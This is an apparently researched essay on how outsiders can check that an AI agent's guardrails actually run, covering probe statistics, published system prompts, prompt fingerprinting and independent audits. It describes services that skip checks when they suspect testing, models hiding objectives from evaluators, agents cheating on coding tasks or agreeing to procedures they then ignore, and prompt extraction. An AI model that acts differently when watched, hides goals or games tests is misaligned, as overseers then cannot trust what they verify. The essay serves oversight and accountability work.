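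If the guardrail's code is public, users can test the agent better by running that code on the replies they receive. If the published fact checker clearly rejects a reply that the service let through, the service either did not run the checker on that reply or ran an altered version. If the checker accepts the reply, the user learns nothing, because the reply would have looked the same whether or not the service ran the checker. Users also can't test tool calls this way, because they never see them. The test is less conclusive when the guardrail relies on a language model, because the model's verdict on the same text may vary between runs.

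The biggest obstacle is that users have no reference sample to compare the service with. Someone testing a reseller of GPT-5 can buy genuine replies from OpenAI, but nobody outside ALICE has a copy of its assistant with the private prompt and the guardrail switched on. Comparing the service with the bare underlying model doesn't help, because even an honestly run agent has a system prompt that changes its wording. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of tests on short replies and 99% of tests on longer ones.

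Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, added system prompts to genuine models and found that the MMD test wrongly reported a substitution in 67% of cases and the rank-based test in 53%. Their own method uses the model's choice of tools instead of its text. They offer it several tools that do the same job, such as email through Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo, and count its choices over 20 tasks with 50 tries each. This distinguished all 630 pairs of models they compared, and added prompts caused false alarms in only 7% of cases.

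AgentProv is a clear advance in checking which model an agent runs on. It works because the agent's choice of tool depends little on the developer's prompt, so the method cannot show what the prompt contains or whether a guardrail checks the reply. It also requires giving the agent a new set of tools to choose from, which someone chatting with a finished bot usually can't do.

Even when a test correctly detects a difference, it doesn't show the cause. Miao and colleagues point out that a black-box comparison alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from added tools, document searches or other software around the model. A missing guardrail would be another possible explanation. A tester can also compare the service's replies with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest for spotting changes over time. That might show that something changed in March, for example, but the developer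 may just have updated the model. This comparison would also miss a guardrail that had never been on.

A service can also treat requests differently if it suspects they are tests, so the results may not show how it treats ordinary customers. Testers can reduce this risk by sending requests that look like normal use. But the requests most likely to expose a missing guardrail are unusual by design, which also makes them the easiest to recognise as tests.

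### How many probes would it take?

Suppose a developer skips a guardrail on 1% of requests, chosen at random, and half of the tester's probes would reveal the skip if it happened. Each probe then has a 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%, chance of exposing it. The chance that *m* probes expose at least one skip is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^*m*

A tester who sends 100 probes has about a 39% chance of detecting a skipped guardrail. Reaching a 95% chance takes 598 probes, or about 5,990 if the developer skips the guardrail on only 0.1% of requests.

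Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove a general version of this result for rerouted models. If a service reroutes a share ε of requests and a fraction *q* of the rerouted replies show a telltale sign, then ln(1/δ)/(ε*q*) requests are enough to keep the chance of missing the rerouting below δ. With the numbers above, the formula gives 600, slightly more than the exact answer. The formula relies on honest replies almost never showing the sign. When honest and dishonest replies look much alike, the number of requests needed grows with 1/ε² instead, so halving ε quadruples it.

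That less favourable case may be common for guardrails, because even a guardrail that always runs will let some bad replies through. A tester who sees one harmful answer in 600 has to decide whether the guardrail was off or made a mistake. To do that, the tester needs to know the guardrail's normal error rate on similar questions and collect enough failures to show that the service exceeds it.

The calculation also assumes that skips are spread evenly over time. A filter that is down for about 14 minutes a day also misses roughly 1% of a steady stream of requests, but a tester who sends all 598 probes while the filter is running will not catch the outage. Spreading the probes over several weeks would make outages easier to catch, but the developer could still change the settings after the last probe.

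A clean result therefore gives only limited evidence about past replies. If 598 probes find nothing, a service that skipped the guardrail on a random 1% of requests would probably have been caught, but that doesn't show whether the guardrail will run on the next reply. If the developer does skip it on 1% of requests, the next customer still has a one in 100 chance of getting an unchecked answer, however many probes came before.

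### Can behavioural tests support strong safety claims?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues more broadly that studying a model's behaviour, however carefully, cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives, will not slip out of human control or lacks catastrophic capabilities. Some laws and policies ask for evidence of these claims. The argument also applies to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

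Their main reason is that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it, so the results cannot favour one explanation over the other. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the claim is stronger than the evidence supports, though a fragile claim may still be true.

One objection is that aviation and medical regulators also rely on tests and estimates of risk, and people accept the results. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions these products have to work in. This is a fair point about how much a test of an AI system can cover, but the difference is one of degree. It does not show that behavioural evidence can never support a claim that something is absent.

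The argument about identical records is stronger, but it depends on whether the system can recognise a test. If test requests were a random sample of real ones and indistinguishable from them, the system could not behave well only during tests, and testers could put an upper limit on its failure rate. For example, 3,000 such requests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. That may be good enough when a failure means wrong opening hours on a shop's website. To show with the same confidence that a disastrous failure happens less than once in a million requests, testers would need about three million requests without one. Even under these ideal conditions, testing is a poor way to rule out rare catastrophes, so Seth and Sankarapu are right about the most serious claims.

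Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to examine the inside of the model. One technique is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity (unrelated to the probe questions above). In a study they cite, linear probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Critics answer that such evidence could be just as fragile as behavioural evidence, because a probe may pick up a pattern that has little to do with why the model behaves as it does. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the most serious objection to their proposal. They suggest requiring three kinds of internal evidence to agree, and say that if a trial of this fails, governments should ask developers for narrower claims. Their case against relying on behaviour alone is therefore better supported than their alternative.

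They also say what would change their minds, such as evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives over the next two or three years, before models are released and without looking inside them.

The argument about identical records also applies to guardrails. A developer who runs the fact checker only on suspected tests gets the same test results as one who runs it on every reply. But examining the model would not help here, because the model doesn't show whether the server ran the guardrail. Outsiders would need a trustworthy record of which program handled each reply.

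Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a certain ability, how biased its answers are or how robust it is to a specified kind of disturbance. Claims about how well a guardrail works are of this kind. If the guardrail's code is public, anyone can measure its error rate without help from the developer who uses it.

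## Would publishing the agent's prompts and code settle the matter?

A developer could publish the whole agent, including the system prompt and the control software, rather than only the guardrail. Anyone could then read ALICE's prompt and find the instruction to exaggerate, or search the code and see that replies never pass through the fact checker. Testers could also run their own copy of the agent with the guardrail on and compare its replies with the service's replies, which would give them the reference sample they lack.

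### What readers find in system prompts

*AISPA* (2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and classed each as protective of users or problematic for them. Some companies averaged more than 60 protective instructions per product, and others fewer than five. Problematic instructions were common across the industry. These counts are a rough guide at best, because one instruction to exaggerate could outweigh 60 protective ones. But users who see only the replies would have trouble noticing even large differences such as these.

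Reading a prompt may also change how much people trust the agent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants learned only that they were talking to an AI. Others also learned which opinion the chatbot was promoting and that it had been instructed to hide this, and they could read its full instructions. The fuller disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. It combined the prompt with a plain warning and a banner, so the prompt alone might have had less effect. Few customers would read several pages of instructions before asking about a share price, but journalists or researchers could read them and warn everyone else.

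### Would developers lose their trade secrets?

Jin and colleagues say it is unrealistic to make developers open their agents to public audits, because system prompts and other components are proprietary. They offer no evidence for this, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PromptCOS* why some prompts are expensive to develop. A developer can use software to search for the wording that scores best on a particular task, which takes labelled examples, expertise and computing power. The resulting prompt may be most of what a small developer owns, and if it were published, a competitor could copy it in seconds. The public would learn very little from it, because such prompts are often unreadable to humans.

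Some developers manage without this secrecy. OpenClaw's code is free to everyone, and xAI has released the control software of its coding agent, Grok Build, under a licence that allows commercial reuse. However, xAI also sells access to its models, so it still has a product if it gives away the software around them. A two-person company that rents its model from somebody else may have nothing else to sell. The open agents show that a developer can succeed without secret control software, but not that every developer could afford to publish.

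Prompts are also harder to keep secret than developers might hope. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which outsiders extracted prompts from commercial systems more than 80% of the time. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, includes prompts attributed to Google's and xAI's products. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) used a leaked copy to compare two versions of the prompt for Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that Anthropic had relaxed its rules against bullet points.

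Publishing a prompt that has already leaked reveals little more. But leaks are a poor substitute for publication, because a leaked text may be incomplete or out of date, and the developer has no duty to correct it. Leaks also reveal less about the control software than about prompts. The model must be given the prompt and can be tricked into repeating it, but it may never be given the code that decides whether a guardrail runs.

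The trade-secret argument is therefore strongest for small developers with expensive prompts and weakest for large companies whose prompts are already circulating. It is also weaker for guardrails than for prompts, because many developers use a guardrail that someone else published, and naming the exact version and settings would reveal little of their own work.

### Is the published prompt the one in use?

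The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that two of eight leading AI companies, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts of their main chatbots. But even a developer that publishes all its prompts and code could run something different.

Anthropic has published prompts for Claude since August 2024 and promised to log its changes. But according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It uses unpublished versions in other chats, including all those with web search on, and elsewhere. The published updates also don't apply to the API, which other developers use to build agents on Claude. The Future of Life Institute noted that in 2025 the published text also lacked the descriptions of Claude's tools, which set out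 the actions an agent can take.

Readers can therefore see what Anthropic says it tells Claude in one kind of chat and how that text has changed. Anthropic is open about the limits of what it publishes, and there is no sign that it posts false prompts, but readers have only its word that a particular chat used the published text.

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub after unauthorised changes to them, including one in May 2025 that led Grok to make racially charged statements. The company promised to keep the collection up to date. Two months later came the antisemitic posts that xAI blamed on an outdated instruction. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, compared xAI's explanation with the published prompts. xAI had quoted a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and that line appeared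 nowhere in the published history. Willison blamed xAI's practice of updating the collection by hand and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live.

A gap like this can occur without bad faith, but Willison could spot this one only because xAI itself had quoted the missing line. Otherwise, readers would have had no reason to doubt the incomplete record. As of September 2026, xAI had last updated the collection on 18 November 2025. The collection alone doesn't show whether xAI stopped changing the prompts or stopped publishing the changes.

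Asking a chatbot to recite its prompt doesn't prove which prompt it is running on. When a user appeared to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary version's prompt by searching the web. A chatbot with web access could likewise repeat a published prompt that it isn't running on.

### Can a test show that a known prompt is in use?

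Researchers have developed tests for this, mainly to help developers catch competitors who steal their prompts. In the method that Chen and colleagues propose, the owner sends about 25 questions to the original service, collects three replies to each and converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The tester then sends the same questions to the suspected copy. For each question *k*, the test calculates

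δₖ = (similarity of the suspect's replies to the original's) − (similarity of an unrelated prompt's replies to the original's)

A positive δₖ suggests a copy. On one set of general-knowledge questions, average similarity to the original's replies was 0.937 for the copies' replies and about 0.846 for replies under an unrelated prompt, so δ averaged 0.091. Across four model families and eight sets of questions, the test scored 0.876 when the original and copy ran on the same model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they ran on different models, it scored 0.725.

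The test is much less useful for checking a published prompt. Thieves often reword stolen prompts, so Chen and colleagues designed the test to match reworded versions, and it scored at least 0.889 even after another model had completely rewritten the prompt. A user who doubts a published prompt needs a test that detects small changes. If ALICE published its prompt without the line about exaggerated projections, the rest of the text might still be enough for a match.

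Harmless changes can also make the test unreliable. On a task with very short answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone cut the test's score from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing. Chen and colleagues tested only single replies, not agents that use tools over several steps.

Yang and colleagues put a mark in the prompt instead. They add a few tokens that make the model return a set signal when asked a special question. The replies matched the signal 99.3% on average. A developer could publish the question so anyone could check for the mark. But a correct signal would show only that the marked text was present, and the developer could have added other instructions after it. Once the question was public, a dishonest developer could also program the service to recognise it and return the signal without using the prompt.

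Counting tokens is a simpler way to look for added text. Many services report how many tokens the model read, and the user can compare this with the length of the message and any published prompt. Wang and colleagues did this without published prompts for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and 44% reported a different count from the one the model's official format implied. Nine always reported more tokens than expected. The largest surplus was 25 tokens, enough for a short instruction, but five had only one extra token, which may be a matter of formatting. The provider could falsify the count, and the count would not reveal that the developer had replaced a sentence with another of the same length. Someone chatting with a Telegram bot normally doesn't see a count.

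Outsiders can also watch for changes over time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for inputs on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, even with randomness set to the minimum. A tiny change to the system can alter how often each word appears, which a tester can detect by repeating these inputs regularly. If the mix shifted on a day when the developer's published log showed no change, the tester would have a reason to ask questions.

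A developer may not answer users who ask why a service changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints it monitored every hour for more than four months. When the researchers asked some of the providers what had happened, two of them, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details. An edited prompt is only one possible cause of such a change. The paper also mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one Claude model. Publishing the prompts would not have revealed those faults.

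### Models do not always follow their instructions

Even if readers could be certain that the published prompt was the one in use, they still wouldn't know how the agent would behave. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared what an agent for personal reflection did with what its prompt told it to do. The prompt asked for gently challenging follow-up questions, but the agent challenged people only 1.2% of the time, and more than half of the participants finished all four activities without being challenged. The agent followed countable rules, such as limits on length, more closely.

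A reader may also misjudge an instruction because its effect depends on the model. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) added the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to several models' prompts, and the instruction worked much better on some models than on others. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, reports that models tend to lose track of instructions when the text is long or the rules conflict.

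Some behaviour does not come from the prompt. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction to the prompt to rely on independent analysis. Outsiders could see this correction because the prompt was published, but they would have had little chance of predicting the problem from the earlier version.

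Prompts can still have a large effect on an agent's behavior, but someone has to test the agent to find out whether they do. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites one experiment in which stricter instructions cut cheating on programming tasks from over 85% to as low as 1%, and another in which Claude Sonnet 4 always agreed to follow a procedure but never followed it.

Publication makes such tests more realistic. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested Claude models for odd behaviour they had picked up in training, then repeated the tests with Anthropic's published system prompts. The failures became much rarer but did not disappear. Testing only without those prompts would have overestimated how often the failures occur in the finished product.

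Published code reveals more about a guardrail's behaviour when the guardrail applies fixed rules. If the code blocks every payment above $500, a competent programmer can tell from reading it what it will do. A guardrail that uses a second model to classify replies as "misleading" has the same weakness as a prompt, because its code doesn't show how that model will classify a particular sentence.

### Would users still need to see the prompt?

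Publishing an agent's prompt and code does not show that a guardrail ran, because a service could publish the files without using them. Users can avoid this problem by running an open agent such as OpenClaw themselves, since they then control its code and settings, but they have to give up the hosted service.

A user also doesn't need to see the prompt to know that a guardrail ran. A trustworthy record of the program that handled a reply could show this while the prompt stayed secret. But someone outside the company would need to be able to inspect the guardrail's code. Otherwise, the record would show only that some unknown program had run, and a real fact checker would look the same as one that approves everything.

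Such a record would still not show that the company told its assistant to sell shares, which anyone reading ALICE's prompt would see at once. A fact checker might catch the exaggerated projections, but probably not the effects of an instruction never to mention competing investments. Somebody outside the company has to read the prompt to find an instruction like that directly, but the prompt does not have to be made public.

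## Can an independent auditor vouch for the agent?

An auditor could read ALICE's prompt under a confidentiality agreement, find the instruction to exaggerate, and publish only a conclusion about it. Companies already share secrets this way when they open their accounts to financial auditors or pay specialists to try to break into their networks. Jin and colleagues reject the idea for agents, writing without giving evidence that relying on a trusted third party is not viable in decentralised deployments, "where no universally trusted auditor exists". They are probably right that no such auditor exists, but users may not need an auditor that everyone trusts. The bigger obstacle is that an audit covers a period of time, while a user wants to know about one reply.

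### What an auditor does

Suppose ALICE hires an auditor to check its claim that the fact checker runs on every reply. They first agree on the scope of the audit, which might include the assistant on ALICE's website but not the version in its phone app. ALICE then gives the auditor access to source code, server settings, logs and staff.

The logs contain too many replies to examine them all, so the auditor picks a random sample. If ALICE skipped the checker on 1% of replies, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one skip. The outside tester in the earlier example needed 598 probes for the same result, because half of the probes would not have revealed a skip even if one had happened. An auditor with good logs can identify every skip in the sample, but has to make sure that the logs are complete and unedited.

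The auditor's report describes what the auditor examined, the dates covered, and the result. SOC 2, a common kind of security report for online services, comes in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often between three and twelve months. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and often shows the report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

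### The case for auditing

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Some facts about safety have to stay confidential because criminals or competitors could use them, and others mean little without an expert to interpret them. Publication therefore can't give the public good reason to trust these companies, and outsiders are right to doubt companies that assess themselves. An independent expert with access to confidential material avoids both problems.

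Brundage and colleagues also make an economic argument for audits. A careful developer pays for safety work, while a careless one can make the same claims without paying for it. If customers can't tell the two apart, the careless developer's lower costs give it an advantage. One audit can show the difference to thousands of customers, who would otherwise each have to investigate. As evidence that outside examination helps, they cite tests by British and American government institutes, which found problems that developers then fixed before releasing their models.

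An audit's value depends on how deeply the auditor investigated. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the reader still has to accept without evidence.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What the reader must still assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | The company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 |
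| AAL-2, moderate | Months; many internal documents, interviews, some continuous monitoring | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked test results | The sampled areas are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and extensive monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
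| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks, or an unknown attack on well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. They consider AAL-1 the best that auditors achieved in 2025. They recommend it as the minimum for advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As of January 2026, they did not think the two highest levels were feasible. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

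The column of assumptions matters most in a case like ALICE's. At AAL-1, the auditor largely trusts the company's statements, so a company that lied to its customers could lie to the auditor too. At AAL-2, the auditor would probably notice if an honest but careless company had left its fact checker off, but might still miss a company that kept a clean set of logs for the audit and ran something else for customers. A badge reading "independently audited" doesn't show which level it refers to, and people tend to assume too much. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud, when most audits offer much less.

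The top level also requires hardware attestation, in which a chip or other hardware provides evidence of which software a computer has loaded. Jin and colleagues use the same kind of tool, so the most demanding audits would include such evidence rather than serve as an alternative to it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that can be cleanly verified or refuted, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to an audit meant to establish that an agent is safe, but a much weaker one to an audit of a guardrail, because a claim like "version 2.1 of this fact checker ran on every reply in March" is either true or false, and the auditor knows what to look for.

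### Do users need an auditor that everyone trusts?

Brundage and colleagues write that auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and that companies and assessors usually worked under private contracts with few common standards. It is hard to imagine one organisation that Telegram, a European bank and the governments of China and the United States would all accept as a judge of AI agents.

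Each user needs only an auditor that they trust. Web browsers handle a similar problem without a universal authority. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and the browser accepts certificates from dozens of organisations in many countries. The browser's maker keeps the list of accepted organisations and can remove them. In 2011, for example, browser makers dropped the Dutch company DigiNotar after intruders used its systems to issue false certificates. A messaging platform could keep a similar list of auditors for the bots it carries.

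Website certificates show that a list of trusted organisations can work internationally, but agent auditors may not be as cheap or as consistent as certificate issuers. Auditing an agent is much harder than checking a certificate request, which often requires only an automatic test of whether the applicant controls a web address.

Proof-of-guardrail also requires a trusted third party, because its users have to trust the company that makes or runs the secure hardware. Jin and colleagues argue that the developer already depends on such a company to host the agent, so users don't have to trust an additional organisation. That is a reasonable advantage to claim, but it only reduces the number of organisations users have to trust. The lack of a universally trusted auditor therefore doesn't rule out independent auditing. Platforms, governments and auditors could agree on whom to accept, although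 this would take time and money, and rival governments might never agree.

### Small agents that keep changing

The number of agents is a harder practical problem. Jin and colleagues expect AI programming tools to bring in a "long tail" of developers, many people who each publish one or two agents. They put the price of an ordinary server that can run an OpenClaw bot at $0.0104 an hour, or about $91 a year. The cheapest audit in the table costs more than 3,000 times as much as a year of hosting.

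That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the table's prices are for examinations of advanced AI systems, and checking whether one bot runs one guardrail should cost far less. But even a $2,000 audit would be too expensive for a hobbyist who offers a bot for free.

Agents also change often. The developer may edit the prompt, add a tool, relax a filter or switch to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An agent updated weekly would need a new audit, or at least a new check, every week.

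Auditors could reduce the cost by examining parts that many agents share. If thousands of bots used the same hosting platform, one audit could establish that the platform applied its guardrail whenever a customer turned it on. The auditor would still need to know which customers had turned it on, but the platform might be able to report that automatically. Many agents also share an underlying model. Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of a business that builds on someone else's model fully credible only if somebody has audited that model as well, and one good audit of the model would serve every such business. The number of agents is therefore a problem of cost, but individual audits are too expensive for small developers for now.

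### Whom current law reaches

Legislators have so far directed audit and disclosure rules at the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large one as a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers, the act requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

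Neither law makes developers hire an auditor. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so.

A hobbyist with a Telegram bot falls far outside all three laws, and many large companies that offer agents seem to as well. HubSpot's revenue is well above $500 million, but its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models. California's law also addresses a different subject, catastrophic risks such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An auditor reviewing a company's plan to prevent such a disaster would have no particular reason to check whether a fact checker ran on investment advice.

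Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal in a similar way. They leave out companies that only deploy or integrate systems built by others, arguing that the model's developer controls its basic behaviour and that improving the model benefits every product built on it. This is a sensible use of scarce auditors, but it excludes cases like ALICE, where the company's sales prompt and disabled fact checker are not the model developer's work.

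### One report, many replies

Suppose a wealthy developer hires an auditor that everybody trusts and gives it full access. The auditor examines three months of logs and issues a clean report on 1 April. Like a clean black-box test, the report can't show that the guardrail ran on a reply from 15 April.

The report also doesn't show whether the guardrail ran for a given reply within the three months. If all 299 sampled log entries are clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that the developer skipped the guardrail on less than 1% of replies. On a service that sent a million replies, nearly 10,000 could still have gone unchecked, and the auditor couldn't tell users which ones.

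Continuous monitoring narrows the gap. At AAL-3, auditors would monitor the company's systems automatically, and their certificates would lapse when something important changed. But to vouch for each reply, the auditor would have to observe it, which it could do by running the guardrail on its own servers and signing every answer that passed. Users who trusted the auditor would then have good evidence, but the auditor would be part of the service. It would see all the conversations, and the bot would stop if its servers failed. In proof-of-guardrail, a public program on isolated hardware runs the guardrail and signs the answers instead.

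Because of this difficulty, a periodic audit cannot support any claim about a particular reply, even with a bigger budget or a more trusted auditor. This may not matter to a bank choosing a supplier, if it only needs to know that the supplier rarely skips its checks. But someone about to invest their savings based on one answer has reason to want assurance that the checks ran for that answer.

### Who pays the auditor?

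An auditor who depends on a company for income has a motive to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at the American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Website privacy seals are a closer parallel to a safety badge on an AI agent. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that displayed a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with sites that did not. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated tests downloaded each site's software to look for spyware and signed up with new email addresses to see whether spam followed. By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the roughly 528,000 sites without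 it.

Edelman attributes the difference to adverse selection. The issuer did little to verify how sites behaved, so a bad site could get the seal almost as easily as a good one, and sites with something to hide had more to gain from it. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. This suggests it did not arise only because the sites seeking a seal were mostly shops and other commercial services, which have more opportunities to misbehave than simpler sites.

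The study shows that a seal can be a sign that a site is less trustworthy if the issuer doesn't check much, but it doesn't show that seals make sites worse. Almost 95% of the certified sites passed the tests, and sites certified by BBBOnLine, which vetted applicants more strictly, did slightly better than average. In 2014, the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual review of certified companies more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe settled.

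A more recent dispute concerns Delve, an American start-up that sold software for obtaining security certifications such as SOC 2. On 18 March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused it of faking much of this work. Inc., an American business magazine, summarised the allegations as identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls, and certifications outsourced to unaccredited firms overseas. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error.

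Delve disputed the accusations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. According to Analytics Drift, it also said that it was an automation platform and that independent auditors issued the final reports. Templates could explain a lot of shared wording, even a shared typo, since many companies use the same cloud services and have similar controls, but they could not explain invented evidence, if Delve or its partners invented any.

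Inc. reported that several Delve customers, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, announced they were moving to competitors. According to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*, the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and Delve's chief operating officer, Selin Kocalar, wrote that the two had "parted ways". WeMoral mentions a class action. Customers and investors may leave to protect their own reputations, so their departure doesn't prove the allegations.

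If they are true, some of Delve's customers may have shown their own clients worthless certificates in good faith. A user who sees a certificate on an agent's website would therefore need to know who examined the evidence and whether that examiner had any reason to look closely.

Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them less lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. In a randomised trial, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass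 a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Applying this approach to AI agents would require somebody other than the developer to control the payments.

### An auditor who can't show the evidence

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, takes no payment from the companies it examines. It relies on donations, although AI companies give it free usage and access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In autumn 2026 it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work included about 15 interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, which is more than half a year's work for one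 person.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

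The agreement also let METR share its main conclusions about risk, and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. This matters more than usual because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, so another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different figure.

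The public still learned information that Anthropic had left out of its public report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's decision to publish that assessment suggests it was not trying to please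 Anthropic.

A guardrail audit should need fewer redactions, because an auditor can report that the fact checker ran on all 299 sampled replies without revealing anything about the prompt. Redaction is a greater danger for findings about the prompt itself. If ALICE had the right to remove all non-public information, it could delete the sentence about exaggerated projections and leave a report that was accurate but useless. Customers who rely on an audit should therefore find out whether the developer could edit the report and whether the auditor was free to disclose any edits.

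In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), published while METR's assessment was under way, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It listed expertise and financial independence among its requirements for evaluators. These are good terms, but Anthropic offered them by choice, and a less open company could refuse.

### What only an auditor can judge

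Auditors are most useful for questions that call for judgement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A cryptographic proof could show that a particular program had added up the answers correctly, but not that Anthropic had surveyed enough people or asked them the right questions.

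An auditor of ALICE could ask whether a fact checker is the right safeguard for an assistant that gives investment advice, since a fact checker can miss misleading omissions. To find out, the auditor could read the private prompt, try the assistant with questions from inexperienced investors, and compare the answers with what a careful adviser would tell them.

The auditor could also look beyond the product with the badge. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and overlooks a riskier one. ALICE might run the fact checker on its website but not in its phone app or in a version for one large customer. A proof attached to a reply on the website would be valid, but it would not show whether the other versions run the fact checker. An auditor with access to the company's records could find out how many versions there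 are.

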